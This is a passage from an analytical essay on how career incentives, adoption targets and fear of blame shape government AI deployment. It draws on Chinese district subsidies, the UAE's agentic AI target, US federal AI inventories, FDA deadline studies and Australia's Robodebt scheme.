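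Some evidence suggests that career incentives played a role. Cheng notes that the wave took place at district level, while Beijing and Shanghai offered no incentives specific to OpenClaw, although Caixin reports that Shanghai ran a developer competition. A district in a Chinese city has roughly the rank of a county, and results seem to help promotion most clearly for county leaders. The Party secretaries of Beijing and Shanghai already sit on the Politburo and have much less need to prove themselves. However, those two cities have so many AI companies that they may not have needed to follow a fad.

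The other suggestive evidence comes from the official quoted in Nikkei Asia. She said that many of the OpenClaw policies were "simply following the trend" and that her province had little basis for an AI industry. Her city had nevertheless set up an AI task force with nine working groups and would soon issue its own OpenClaw policies. She said officials had to keep talking about AI, "otherwise you may appear to lag behind."

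The official's remark fits the career argument almost exactly, including the prediction that places with no particular strength in AI will join in. But it is one anonymous quote in an article about a craze, and the journalist had reason to choose a vivid one. It shows that at least one official feels the pressure, but not how many others do. She did not say who might think her city was lagging, or that anyone had lost a promotion over it. She also spoke of talking about AI, not launching it. If a task force and a policy paper are enough to look up to date, officials can satisfy their superiors without putting anything risky into use. She did praise AI for making official documents easier to write.

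Stronger evidence came in October 2026, again from Longgang. Xinhua's *从“建项目”到“育场景”* (2026) ("From building projects to nurturing uses") describes a scheme, running since 2024, to try new technology in public construction projects. Of these projects, 131 involve AI. The district treats officials' record of innovation as an important reference when deciding promotions. On 20 October, three months after the campaign against vanity projects ended, China's main planning agency named the scheme a national model.

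Longgang's scheme explicitly counts the adoption of new technology towards promotion. It does not cover the OpenClaw subsidies, and it rewards innovation in general, with no bonus for launching early. It also requires experts to assess the technology beforehand and track the results, which gives officials some reason to choose technology that works. One successful trial, of ceiling microphones that suppress classroom noise, began in a single Longgang school and spread to more than 200 schools across Shenzhen.

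The district has also reduced what officials stand to lose. Its technology bureau, the Party's discipline commission and the audit office have jointly issued a list of matters for which officials will not be held liable if an innovation goes wrong. The list may save useful projects from overcautious managers, but it also removes one of the few reasons an official already inclined to launch in June might delay.

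## Adoption speed as a performance target

Longgang counts officials' record of innovation towards promotion but does not give them a number to reach. An adoption target sets such a number, and the behaviour it encourages depends on what is being counted.

Some figures measure use by counting accounts, prompts or people. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, reports that 1.5 million Defense Department staff were using commercial AI tools in June 2026. Others measure launches by counting what goes live. The United Arab Emirates delivered 471 digital projects in 2025, according to the technology site tbreak (2026). Still others measure how well a service works, such as the number of days the US government takes to process an employee's retirement.

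Figures on harm avoided would count the faults that tests caught in time, which a government can publish, as Amsterdam did with Smart Check. A benefits system with a hidden fault would affect the four kinds of figure very differently:

| Measure | Example | Effect of the hidden fault |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Caseworkers with accounts | None, since they use a faulty system as often as a sound one |
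| Launches | Systems in operation | None |
| Quality of service | Days to decide a claim | Small, and wrongly rejecting claims at speed could even improve the figure |
| Harm avoided | Faults that testers caught before launch | The figure rises if testers find the fault |

Governments publish figures on use and launches much more often than figures on harm avoided. The UAE's results for 2025 included 308 million digital transactions and 15.8 million app downloads. They also included a measure of quality, 92% customer satisfaction with priority services, but that score could stay the same even if a system wrongly cut off one claimant in a hundred.

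### The UAE's two-year target

On 23 April 2026 the UAE Cabinet announced that half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations would run on AI agents within two years. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, the prime minister, said the government would assess ministers, directors general and agencies over this period. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* lists the criteria as their ability to adopt the change, their speed in implementing the new standards, their understanding of the technology and their mastery of AI tools. His shorter version on X, quoted in The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI*, gives "speed of adoption, quality of implementation and mastery of AI".

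Quality appears in the shorter version but not the longer one, and safety appears in neither. The announcement does not give the weight of each criterion or the consequences for a slow minister. Even so, the UAE's prime minister has publicly told his ministers that speed counts. Such direct evidence is hard to find elsewhere, and researchers have argued for decades about what Chinese officials' superiors reward.

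The target is vague because the announcement does not define when a service counts as converted. The federal government had 1,633 digital services in 2025, so if officials count by service, it would have to convert about 816 of them in two years, or more than one a day. Agencies could game such a target by converting many simple services and leaving the difficult ones alone, which would be fairly safe.

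The launches began quickly, in May, when the government introduced four agents at a retreat for more than 400 ministers and officials. The agents cover procurement, tax audits, customer service and technical support. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* describes them mostly as help for staff. The customer service agent, for example, finds information for employees who deal with the public. The tax agent is probably the riskiest of the four, since a wrong result could lead to an unjustified audit.

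In June, 50 UAE federal entities each received 90 days to select, design and begin implementing their own AI agent. Later that month, the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs and the Presidential Court each set a target of 75% AI agent deployment and announced awards for staff who build effective agents. Middle East AI News' *UAE government bodies target 75% AI agent deployment* describes the 90-day sprint as the start of a competition across the federal government.

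If the two bodies had only wanted to comply, they would have pledged 50%. Their higher figure resembles Chinese growth targets, which rise as they pass down from one level of government to the next, although here the bodies closest to the top raised the target. Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs, also chairs the taskforce that drives the programme, so his ministry had good reason to set an example. Both bodies may also do office work that AI handles well, in which case 75% could be a sensible goal for them but not for a hospital regulator.

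In August the programme moved into policymaking and strategy, with a workshop for more than 100 officials. In September the government introduced an AI adviser for the Cabinet (Al Amir, 2026, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*). In October Dubai, one of the seven emirates, began a separate programme to assess hundreds of possible uses across 33 of its own government bodies (The National, 2026, *Dubai launches agentic AI accelerator to transform public-facing government services*). On 25 November the Cabinet unveiled FedAI, a shared platform on which federal bodies can build and run agents. *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 17 partners, including Microsoft and Google Cloud, joined within days.

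### Safeguards and results in the UAE

The April plan included safeguards. Ministries were to introduce agents in phases and expand their use based on continuous assessment of performance and impact. At the same meeting, the Cabinet approved a guide to digital projects that emphasises feasibility studies and pilots. The Ministry of Cabinet Affairs included a pilot stage before full launch in its own plan. The government is also training 80,000 federal employees in the use and governance of agents, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Advances Agentic AI Agenda With Federal Framework for Ministries*.

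FedAI could help too. MENA Startup Digest's *UAE Plans FedAi Ecosystem to Support Federal Government AI* reports that the government wants the platform to support common technical and governance standards. Checks built into the platform would cover every ministry that uses it, including those with little expertise, but a fault in it could also affect them all.

Officials have also changed their account of how much the agents will do by themselves. In April Sheikh Mohammed spoke of models that carry out a series of actions "without human intervention". *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) reports that by August officials were working under the rule "human leads, AI enables". That gives people a larger role, but the slogan does not specify which decisions an employee must approve.

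The assessment of ministers, as announced, rewards speed and does not mention these safeguards. A director general who extended a pilot by six months would be following the plan's advice on phasing but could score worse than a colleague who did not extend one. Ninety days is also short, since Amsterdam could not rule out discrimination by Smart Check even after five months of live use. However, the UAE's entities only had to begin implementation within 90 days, so some may have started with a long pilot.

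Announcements about the programme have focused much more on launches, partners and training than on error rates or the share of services converted so far. No serious harm has come to light, but this is weak evidence that the agents are safe, because most public accounts repeat government statements.

The programme's speed does not prove that the assessments caused it, because the president ordered the transformation and agencies would have launched agents even if nobody had mentioned ministers' performance. Omar Al Olama, the minister for AI, gave rivalry with other states as another reason, warning at the May retreat that governments which fall behind risk a widening gap in capability. Career incentives could still affect decisions the order leaves open, such as which services go first and how long testing lasts. If they do, launches should cluster in the months before April 2028, and systems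 launched then should have had shorter pilots than the rest.

### Measures of AI use in American agencies

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that the number of staff using commercial AI tools grew from 80,000 in December 2025 to 1.5 million six months later, which is about 43% of a workforce of 3.5 million. A headcount like this gives the same weight to someone who once used AI to tidy up an email as to someone who relies on it to analyse intelligence, so it doesn't measure how much good the tools do or how much risk they add.

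Michael also said that a report to Congress that would take 200 hours of staff time now takes five, though the saving depends on how long someone then spends checking it. Another official, Jacob Glassman, said that a short-staffed team had used AI to write its best report in five years. Both were judging their own department's work, and Rogelberg considers the quality of the output an open question.

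The civilian agencies publish more, including a yearly public inventory of their uses of AI. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 entries for 2025, 69% more than in 2024 and five times as many as in 2023. Nearly 60% of the entries with a known status were still pilots or had not yet started, so the total overstates the number of launches. The agencies classed 445 uses as high-impact, meaning AI output is the main basis for a decision with serious consequences.

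Agencies must report on testing before launch, impact assessments, monitoring and appeals for high-impact uses. These reports are the closest the American government comes to publishing a measure of harm avoided. More than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information. Agencies may have tested some of these systems without reporting it, but the figure shows that they can put a high-impact system into use without completing its safety record. Meanwhile, each new use they report adds to a total that the administration wants to increase.

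The inventory also leaves out AI used through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that the Trump administration set up in 2025. According to court documents that Rogelberg cites, DOGE used ChatGPT to flag diversity initiatives receiving federal money, and cancelled a museum's $350,000 grant for replacing its heating and ventilation system. The inventory therefore omits a visible harm from a quick and careless use of AI.

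The Office of Personnel Management has a more thoughtful scheme. In the post *Use, Sentiment, Impact*, Starr, a member of its staff, proposes that agencies measure whether people use the tools, whether they would recommend them, and whether results such as retirement processing times improve. The office subtracts the percentage of staff who would not recommend the tools from the percentage who would, giving a score between −100 and +100. Its overall score was +17.9. The director's office scored +95.7, and Retirement Services, which still has a backlog of paper files, scored −38.1.

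Survey respondents gave their lowest rating, 7.3 out of 10, to the statement that AI was improving their unit's performance. Starr concludes that "use is running ahead of felt impact", an unusually candid admission from an agency that promotes AI. But all three measures are about benefits. A tool that staff liked, used daily and found quick could give some retirees the wrong pension, and the measures would show this only if the errors eventually slowed the work down.

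The office also pays $1,000 bonuses to employees who innovate with AI. Senior executives probably have more at stake, because they are rated partly on carrying out the President's policies, and the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encourages agencies to adopt AI faster. Their incentive is less direct than the UAE's, because their superiors decide how much AI matters to a rating.

### Deadlines in drug approval

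No one has yet measured whether adoption targets make government AI less safe. The best evidence on official deadlines and safety comes from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves new medicines for sale in the United States. Until 1992 it had no time limit for reviewing them. Congress then let it collect fees from drug companies, and in return the agency agreed to review nine in ten applications within six months for the most valuable new drugs and 12 months, later 10, for the rest. If it missed the goal, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees.

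In a March 2008 paper in the New England Journal of Medicine, Daniel Carpenter of Harvard, Zucker and Avorn compared drugs approved shortly before the deadline with other drugs. They reported that 14% of the drugs approved near the deadline later received a "black box" warning, a prominent safety notice on the label, or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 3% of the others.

The FDA objected that the data contained mistakes. Carpenter accepted that the team had omitted four or five black box warnings, but replied that the agency's own records had missed many too, and put the raw data online. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected results, which cover drugs approved from 1993 to 2005:

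| | Drugs | Share with a severe safety problem |
|---|---|---|
| Approved near the deadline | 88 | 15% |
| Approved at other times | 226 | 5% |

The risk was therefore about three times as high near the deadline, rather than nearly five times as in the first version. These percentages correspond to roughly 13 drugs near the deadline and 11 others. At the lower rate, about four of the 88 drugs near the deadline would have had severe problems. The finding therefore depends on about nine extra drugs, and reclassifying a few could change it noticeably.

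Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) returned to the question with more data in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. They first used 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 to check whether deadlines changed the timing of approvals. Under a six-month deadline, a high-priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and about 12 times as likely as in the eighth. Drugs reviewed before the deadlines had no such peak. For ordinary drugs, the peak moved from the twelfth month to the tenth when the deadline did, which is hard to explain except by the deadline.

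They then looked at safety in 337 of the drugs reviewed under deadlines, adjusting for the year, the disease, the drug's novelty and priority, and the company's experience. Compared with other drugs, those approved in the last two months before the deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later black box warning and 6.9 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. They suggest that officials cut short the final stage of review, when the agency settles the wording of labels and plans how to manage known risks.

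FDA economist Clark Nardinelli and co-authors Schick and Lanthier dispute this in *Time Enough for Safety*. They argue that the data contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. After cleaning the data and adding factors they considered plausible, they found no robust or statistically significant link between time limits and safety problems.

Part of the gap probably arises because troublesome drugs take longer to review and so end up near the deadline. This cannot easily explain the whole gap, because the comparison group included drugs approved after the deadline, which should have been the most troublesome. The evidence that deadlines cause decisions to bunch together is strong, and the evidence that the bunched decisions are worse is suggestive but disputed.

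Officials may rush even without a formal deadline. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays. Drugs approved in these surges led to more hospitalisations and deaths than drugs approved at other times. It suggests that regulators want to finish pending work by a memorable date.

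The FDA responded that approvals had become more evenly spread since 1992, and that only about 12% of its approvals of entirely new drugs now came in December, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA rush to meet drug approval deadlines doubles adverse patient effects*. That is still almost 50% more than the 8.3% an even spread would put in each month. A Cato Institute research brief (2021) on the same findings proposes spreading approvals over the year, or reviewing some of the drugs from busy periods again before final clearance.

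### What carries over to AI

Carpenter and colleagues' account of why deadlines distort decisions applies closely to AI. Missing a deadline brings a quick and certain penalty, while the damage from a poor decision appears slowly, if at all. A minister with two years to convert half of a department's services to AI is in the same position. The stages most at risk are again the last ones, such as running a live pilot or writing instructions for staff on when to overrule the system.

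Drug approval differs from government AI adoption in other ways that weaken the comparison, and some suggest that the pressure on AI could be worse. The FDA's deadline applies only to its review, which starts after a company has finished years of trials, so haste can harm the review but not the trials. The UAE's deadline covers everything from choosing a service to launching the agent, so haste can also shorten the testing. The FDA judges other organisations' products, whereas a ministry that builds an agent judges its own. The penalty for late drug reviews fell on the FDA's budget, while the UAE assesses individual ministers.

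Other differences make AI safer. Many government systems draft letters or answer simple questions, where a mistake does much less damage than a dangerous medicine. An agency can also switch off an AI agent in a day, although it then has to find and correct the decisions the agent has already made.

The sizes of these effects, such as the threefold risk among drugs approved near a deadline, should not be used as estimates for tax agents or chatbots. To estimate the effect for those systems, a government would need a public record of serious faults found after launch, like the list of black box warnings, along with the launch and target dates. Few governments keep such a record, so a study like Carpenter's would be impossible today for most AI systems.

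### Why governments set adoption targets

The main argument for a target is that agencies may otherwise use almost no AI. In 2025 the 11 small American agencies that reported any AI listed only 60 uses between them, 2% of the total. Brookings interviewed current and former government technologists, who described a risk-averse culture in which people without a supportive superior fall back on conventional methods. Several said that White House directives, under both Biden and Trump, had given them cover to try something new. A target could give every team the same cover.

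Staff at these agencies can describe the drawbacks of delay. One employee in Retirement Services built a tool for a calculation that his unit does by hand about 11,000 times a year, at five to ten minutes each. The tool would save between 900 and 1,800 hours of work a year, and it produces a worksheet that someone can check. He might never have built it without encouragement to experiment.

However, a target that counts speed or use is a clumsy way to get such tools. In the personnel office's survey, only 1.4% of staff said their supervisor discouraged AI use. Far more cited a lack of time to learn (47.5%), doubts about accuracy (34.3%) or worries about security (23.8%). A target might persuade managers to give staff time, but it would not make the tools more accurate. In Retirement Services, where most respondents would not recommend the tools, a target could push people into using something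 that does not yet suit their work. China warned departments against this in its October 2025 guidelines.

The risk from a target also depends on what it covers. If testing and speed compete for the same staff, as in the multitasking model, rewarding speed does the most damage where testing matters most. The United States could exclude high-impact uses from an adoption target and still cover about seven in eight of its listed uses, but agencies would then have a reason to classify uses as low-impact. Agencies have already removed the high-risk label from 32 uses, nine of them law enforcement tools at the Justice Department, after the Trump administration narrowed the definition. In more than half of these cases, agencies said that AI was not the principal basis for the decision.

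## Fear of blame, which can slow deployment

Many people who have worked in government would expect officials to be too slow with AI. An official who approves a system that wrongly cuts off benefits may have to explain it to a minister, an auditor and a newspaper, while one who keeps an old, slow process going rarely has to explain anything. Blame avoidance means choosing the option least likely to bring personal blame, even when another would serve the public better. Applied to AI, the argument runs:

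1. When a new system fails, people can trace the failure to whoever approved it.
2. When a useful system arrives late, nobody can say exactly who lost out, so nobody takes the blame.
3. Those who judge officials react more strongly to failures than to successes.
4. Officials can delay or refuse a system without breaking any rule.

Therefore governments launch useful systems later than they would if officials bore the full consequences of their decisions.

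This is the reverse of what the career-incentives argument concludes, although both arguments start from officials who care how others judge them.

### Failures and delays

Drug approval is the standard example of the first two premises. If the FDA approves a harmful drug, journalists can name the drug and the agency, but if it delays a good one, nobody knows which patients died as a result. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, from a website critical of the agency, argues that years of delay to an important drug may bring little public pressure. According to the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours lighter regulation, manufacturers seldom complain either, because they do not want to antagonise the regulator or alarm investors. Cato calls wrongful refusals "career-friendly". In 1974 the FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, said he could not find one case of a congressional committee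 investigating the agency's failure to approve a drug.

Advocates of faster approval make most of these points, which concern what officials stand to lose, not how many patients the delays harmed. An old but more neutral report by the GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that the FDA often took almost as long to approve an important drug as a less important one, as one would expect if reviewers faced no penalty for delay. In 1992 Congress put the agency's fees at risk if reviews were late, and approvals then bunched just before the deadlines.

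The second premise is a little weaker for AI. A claimant who waits ten weeks for a decision knows about the wait and may complain, but few would think to blame an official who turned down software two years earlier.

*The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (Weaver, 1986) argues that politicians care more about escaping blame than about winning credit, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. To avoid blame, politicians may even give up powers that could win them credit.

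Civil servants answer to politicians more than to voters, but politicians seem to have a similar bias. The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants* reports on research by Donald Moynihan and Poul Nielsen, who found that politicians held officials responsible for poor performance figures but not for good ones. The researchers concluded that officials have more reason to avoid low scores than to seek high ones. If so, even a count of faults caught in testing before launch could hurt an official, because a politician might read a high number as a sign of bad work.

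The fourth premise is the easiest to accept. Battini and Decarolis point out in *Defensive Administration* that much of administrative law guards against officials who serve a private interest. An official who does nothing for fear of personal loss is a separate problem and harder to catch.

### Who would complain

Blame also depends on who notices a mistake. Leaver (2009), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, modelled a regulator who decides whether to cut the price an electricity company may charge. A cut is right only if the company's costs have fallen. The company knows its costs and threatens to publicise any mistaken cut. If the regulator wrongly leaves the price alone, the company stays quiet because it benefits from the higher price.

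Suppose able regulators judge costs correctly 90% of the time, less able ones 60%, and there are equal numbers of each. Outsiders then expect 75% of price cuts to be right. A less able regulator knows that only 60% of their own cuts would be right, so cutting the price would hurt their reputation on average, while leaving it alone hides any mistake. In Leaver's model, less able regulators therefore sometimes leave prices alone even when they think costs have fallen. They do this more often the more they care about their reputation, although they also want to serve the public.

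Leaver tested this on the commissions that regulate electricity prices in American states. Commissioners with longer terms should worry less about what their next employer will think, and so be more willing to challenge a company when its costs fall. If companies were bribing commissioners instead, longer terms should make challenges rarer, because the two sides would have more time to build trust. In the working-paper version, Leaver found that moving from a five-year to a six-year term raised the chance of a price review in a given year by about six percentage points on average, and by about 12 points where operating costs were lowest. Each extra year of term length was associated with household electricity bills about $20 a year lower.

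In Leaver's model, regulators tend to favour whoever can spot their mistakes and complain about them, so the same fear of blame can hurry an AI launch or delay it. An official can avoid complaints by launching if the supplier and the minister notice every month of delay, while wrongly flagged claimants never learn that an algorithm was involved. Waiting draws fewer complaints when journalists and claimants' groups can inspect the flags but nobody records the mistakes of the old process. The bias disappears in the model when outsiders see mistakes in both directions, because a less able official can then no longer avoid exposure by favouring one side.

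### How cautious are agencies?

Surveys suggest that self-protection is common in public administration. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A*, asked 950 managers in a large German public administration how many of their ten most important decisions of the past year were partly defensive. Managers make a defensive decision when they choose an option that protects themselves over the one that is best for the organisation. The average was 2.5. Four in five managers admitted to at least one, and 17% said that at least half of theirs were defensive. The true figures may be higher, since managers had reason to understate them.

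About 35% of the examples these managers gave concerned avoiding conflict, mostly with colleagues or subordinates, and 19% concerned giving in to pressure from superiors. Fear of a public scandal was not the main motive. A manager who gives in to superiors will launch early if they want a launch. Managers in teams that looked for a culprit after an error also reported more defensive decisions, although a survey cannot establish which caused which. *Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment with 315 managers, in which a lack of psychological safety (the sense that one can admit mistakes without punishment) increased defensive decisions when leaders also lacked authenticity. The paper gives a first estimate, for one organisation, that the missed opportunities cost 10.8% of annual revenue.

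The evidence on AI itself comes mainly from American federal agencies. Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) describes a culture in which performance reviews do not reward innovation and staff strongly prefer the status quo. Colleagues had told technologists there, without explanation, that some processes were off limits, including compiling reports in spreadsheets, which software could easily do. Staff in key positions may also have stalled or quietly blocked pilots. They could often do this because many technologists stay only a few years and permanent staff can wait for them to leave.

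Some of this resistance has little to do with blame. DOGE presented AI as a way to shrink the workforce, so staff who blocked a pilot may have been protecting their jobs. The fuller study Brookings published in April 2026 also lists obstacles that would slow down officials who had no fear of blame. Fewer than 3% of the 56,000 technical jobs the government has advertised since 2016 mentioned AI skills. Agencies start planning their budgets a year and a half before the money arrives, and getting approval to survey a system's users can take six to nine months. Most of the evidence on culture comes from interviews with technologists, who may not know why someone blocked their project.

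The White House directives that protected technologists who experimented let officials share the blame for failures, but they do not make the systems safer.

Fear of blame also does not seem to make agencies careful once they deploy a system, since most of the high-impact systems they operate lack complete safety records. Gaps in these records attract little attention until a system fails, so a cautious official can be slow to approve a project and still neglect its safety record.

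### A launch rule

Officials probably weigh credit and blame together. *From Claiming Credit to Avoiding Blame* combined the two motives to explain how American legislators dealt with asbestos from the 1920s to the 1980s. A simple rule, meant only as an illustration, does something similar for an official choosing between an early launch and more tests. The official launches now if

R + K > p·q·L

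R is the credit for launching, and K is the penalty for seeming to lag behind others. On the other side, p is the extra chance of failure from skipping the tests, q is the chance that people trace the failure to this official, and L is the career loss if they do. Here are invented values for two officials with the same system:

| | Ministry with an adoption target | City after a benefits scandal |
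|---|---|---|
| Credit for launching (R) | 1 | 1 |
| Penalty for seeming to lag (K) | 1 | 0 |
| Extra chance of failure (p) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of tracing it to the official (q) | 0.3 | 1 |
| Career loss (L) | 10 | 30 |
| R + K | 2 | 1 |
| p·q·L | 0.3 | 3 |
| Decision | Launch | Wait |

The ministry's values are likely where superiors compare launch figures, officials change posts every few years, and faults are slow to appear. Longgang lowers L further by listing innovation failures for which officials will not be held liable. The city's values are likely where one named person signs the approval, the press is watching, and a recent failure has ended careers, as the childcare benefits affair did in the Netherlands. The Amsterdam alderman who stopped Smart Check was thinking of the parties that would have criticised him for continuing.

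The ministry official would launch at any extra chance of failure below 67%, and the city official would wait at any chance above 3.3%. Both thresholds are far from the 12% that was best for the public in the June-or-December example, where a six-month delay cost the city €1.2 million and a serious fault did €10 million of damage. At a 10% chance of a fault, the expected damage is €1 million, so launching is slightly better and the city official is wrong to wait. If the fault would do €30 million of damage, the expected damage is €3 million and the ministry official is wrong to launch. Neither official's choice changes between the two cases, because their rule includes damage to the public only if it affects their careers.

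A single standard for every case can be too strict for some and too lenient for others, as research on drug trials shows. The usual standard accepts a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that does not work. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) instead used American data on the burden of each disease to find the threshold that would do patients the least harm. In an earlier draft, Montazerhodjat and Lo put the best threshold for pancreatic cancer at 27.9%, since these patients have few other options, but found 2.5% too lenient for prostate cancer. By the same reasoning, a test long enough for software that drafts letters may be far too short for software that stops payments.

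Officials can also change the values in the rule without making the system safer. Artinger and colleagues give the example of managers who hire consultants after making a decision, so that the consultants can take the blame if it goes wrong. If the city official did this and cut q from 1 to 0.3, the expected loss would fall from 3 to 0.9, below the credit of 1, and the launch would go ahead with the same 10% risk. In *The Blame Game*, Hood describes how organisations use public relations, their own structure and standard routines to avoid blame. Hood also argues that blame can be useful because it helps establish who is responsible. Under the launch rule, an official whom nobody could blame would have a q of zero and would launch however dangerous the system was.

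### Buying what everyone else buys

The blame-avoidance argument is weakest when every other agency has already bought the system. If all the other cities buy the same screening software, a cautious city official looks slow, so K rises from 0 to 1. A failure would also do less damage to any one career, since every city made the same choice, so L might fall from 30 to 10. The gain is now 2 and the expected loss is 1, so the official buys the software, even though the official is as afraid of blame as before and the software is just as risky.

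Weaver counted jumping on the bandwagon among the ways politicians avoid blame. Artinger and colleagues likewise warn that defensive decisions can lead to too much risk. They mention investors before the 2008 financial crisis who followed everyone else in buying assets they thought were overpriced. The Chinese official who said colleagues had to keep talking about AI to avoid seeming behind was describing a milder form of the same pressure.

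Copying other cities can be sensible if the first ones tested the software on live cases and published the results, because later buyers then have reason to think the risk is lower. But if each city assumes that the others did the testing, 20 cities may buy software that none of them has tested. A hidden fault would then affect claimants in all 20, and each official could defend the purchase by pointing to the other 19.

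American data fit this account only loosely. Contractors helped develop 72% of the federal AI systems in full use for which agencies recorded the developer, while projects not yet in use were split about evenly between contractors and agency staff. Officials may prefer an outside supplier who can share the blame, but Brookings offers two explanations that are at least as plausible. Agencies may struggle to expand what they build themselves, or their own capacity may have grown recently.

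The same pressure can keep a safer product out of use. An official who chooses a little-known system that did better in tests than the popular one will take the blame for any failure alone, with L back at 30.

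## Four Western procurement cases

Public inquiries and auditors can read officials' emails and question them under oath, so they can sometimes establish what an official knew when making a decision. Four cases have such records, although the Los Angeles one rests mostly on news reports. Only two involve AI. Australia's Robodebt scheme applied a fixed rule and the F-35 is a fighter aircraft, but in both cases a government committed itself before testing could change the decision.

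### Robodebt

Australia pays many benefits fortnightly, and recipients report their earnings for each fortnight, but the tax office records income by the year. From July 2015 the Department of Human Services compared the two by dividing a person's yearly income by 26 and assuming they had earned that amount every fortnight. If the average was higher than the income they had reported, the department asked them to explain, and if they did not, it demanded money back.

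Suppose a woman earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, lost her job, and correctly reported no income while on benefits for the other half. Her yearly income of A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight, so the system would calculate that she had A$6,500 in unreported income while on benefits. The law required evidence of her actual earnings in each fortnight.

A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023. According to a summary of its findings from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, the idea came from a branch of Human Services whose staff were under growing pressure in 2014 to check more claims. Scott Morrison, who became minister for social services that December, wanted savings from benefits. He authorised further work on the proposal in February 2015, and the cabinet's spending committee approved it in March. According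 to the law blog barnoldlaw (2023), the May budget counted A$1.7 billion in savings over five years from the package that contained it, mostly from matching incomes. The officials therefore had a visible achievement before the system had raised any debts.

They had also been warned. In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, advised that a debt calculated by averaging "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". Human Services' own analysis that year found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff had worked out by hand. When Social Services raised objections in January 2015, officials at Human Services removed references to averaging from the proposal but kept averaging in the plan. According to the version that went to the cabinet committee, the way the government assessed income would not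 change.

Human Services ran its pilot in May and June 2015, after the committee had approved the scheme. About 60% of the 2,600 people in it did not respond to the department's attempts to contact them, and the scheme treated silence as acceptance of the debt. The first, partly manual version started on 1 July anyway. Mulgan (2024) writes in *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt* that officials played down the pilot's results because they sensed that their superiors did not want bad news. In November a manager stopped a written briefing on the results from going to Kathryn Campbell, who ran the department. The Royal Commission thought that either someone had told her the results in person or staff had been afraid to tell her.

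The online version started in July 2016 and was drawing loud public criticism by December. In January 2017, the official standing in for Campbell as head of the department asked for legal advice on averaging. The Royal Commission found that Campbell had the work stopped because she was worried that the Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme, might learn that it was unlawful. It also inferred that she stopped the consultants PwC from delivering a critical report because that would be better for the department's reputation "and her own".

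Mulgan notes that officials new to the issue saw at once that the department needed independent advice. One explanation is that newcomers had nothing to lose by asking for it, while those who had built the scheme would have had to explain why they had not asked earlier. If so, keeping officials in post longer would not always help, because those who stay have the most reason to hide past mistakes.

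### Findings about the Robodebt officials

Later investigations supported only part of this. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it, and found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services in 2015 by telling its staff that the scheme would not use averaging. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The investigators referred neither for prosecution, because the law bars prosecutors from using the admissions both made to the investigation.

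The Anti-Corruption Commission cleared Campbell, Morrison and two others of corrupt conduct. It agreed with many of the Royal Commission's criticisms of how officials ran the scheme, but said that serious maladministration is not necessarily corruption. Its finding on Campbell therefore does not settle whether she was protecting her reputation. In 2024, a separate inquiry by the Australian Public Service Commission found that she had breached the public service code of conduct 12 times.

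The two bodies disagree more directly about Morrison. The Royal Commission found that he had allowed the cabinet to be misled because he did not ask an obvious question about the law. The Anti-Corruption Commission accepted that, like other ministers with dozens of proposals to read, he had relied on his department's assurances. The officials involved also told it that he had never said to them that he wanted to avoid changing the law.

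Robodebt did not obviously harm anyone's career while it was running. Campbell became head of Social Services in September 2017, nine months after criticism of the scheme became loud, and later ran the foreign affairs department. Morrison became prime minister in 2018. These appointments don't show that Robodebt helped either of them. Campbell resigned from the public service in 2023, eight years after the cabinet committee's decision, and Withnell and Wilson had retired by the time of the corruption findings.

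Claimants felt the effects much sooner. According to The New Daily (2023), the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, and in 2020 it agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement. By July 2017 the minister for human services knew of at least two suicides that the families blamed partly on the scheme. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) describes how the benefits agency emptied a former nurse's account of A$11,500 overnight, although she had agreed to a payment plan. The scheme never achieved the promised savings.

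Factors other than career incentives help explain the case. The Anti-Corruption Commission attributed Withnell's conduct mainly to his colleagues' "profound ignorance" of benefits law, their failure to involve the department's lawyers, a rushed timetable, and unreasonable pressure from a deputy secretary. It also quoted a judge's advice to favour a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy as an explanation. Ideology mattered too, because ministers wanted to be seen as tough on welfare fraud, though the Royal Commission found that such fraud was minuscule.

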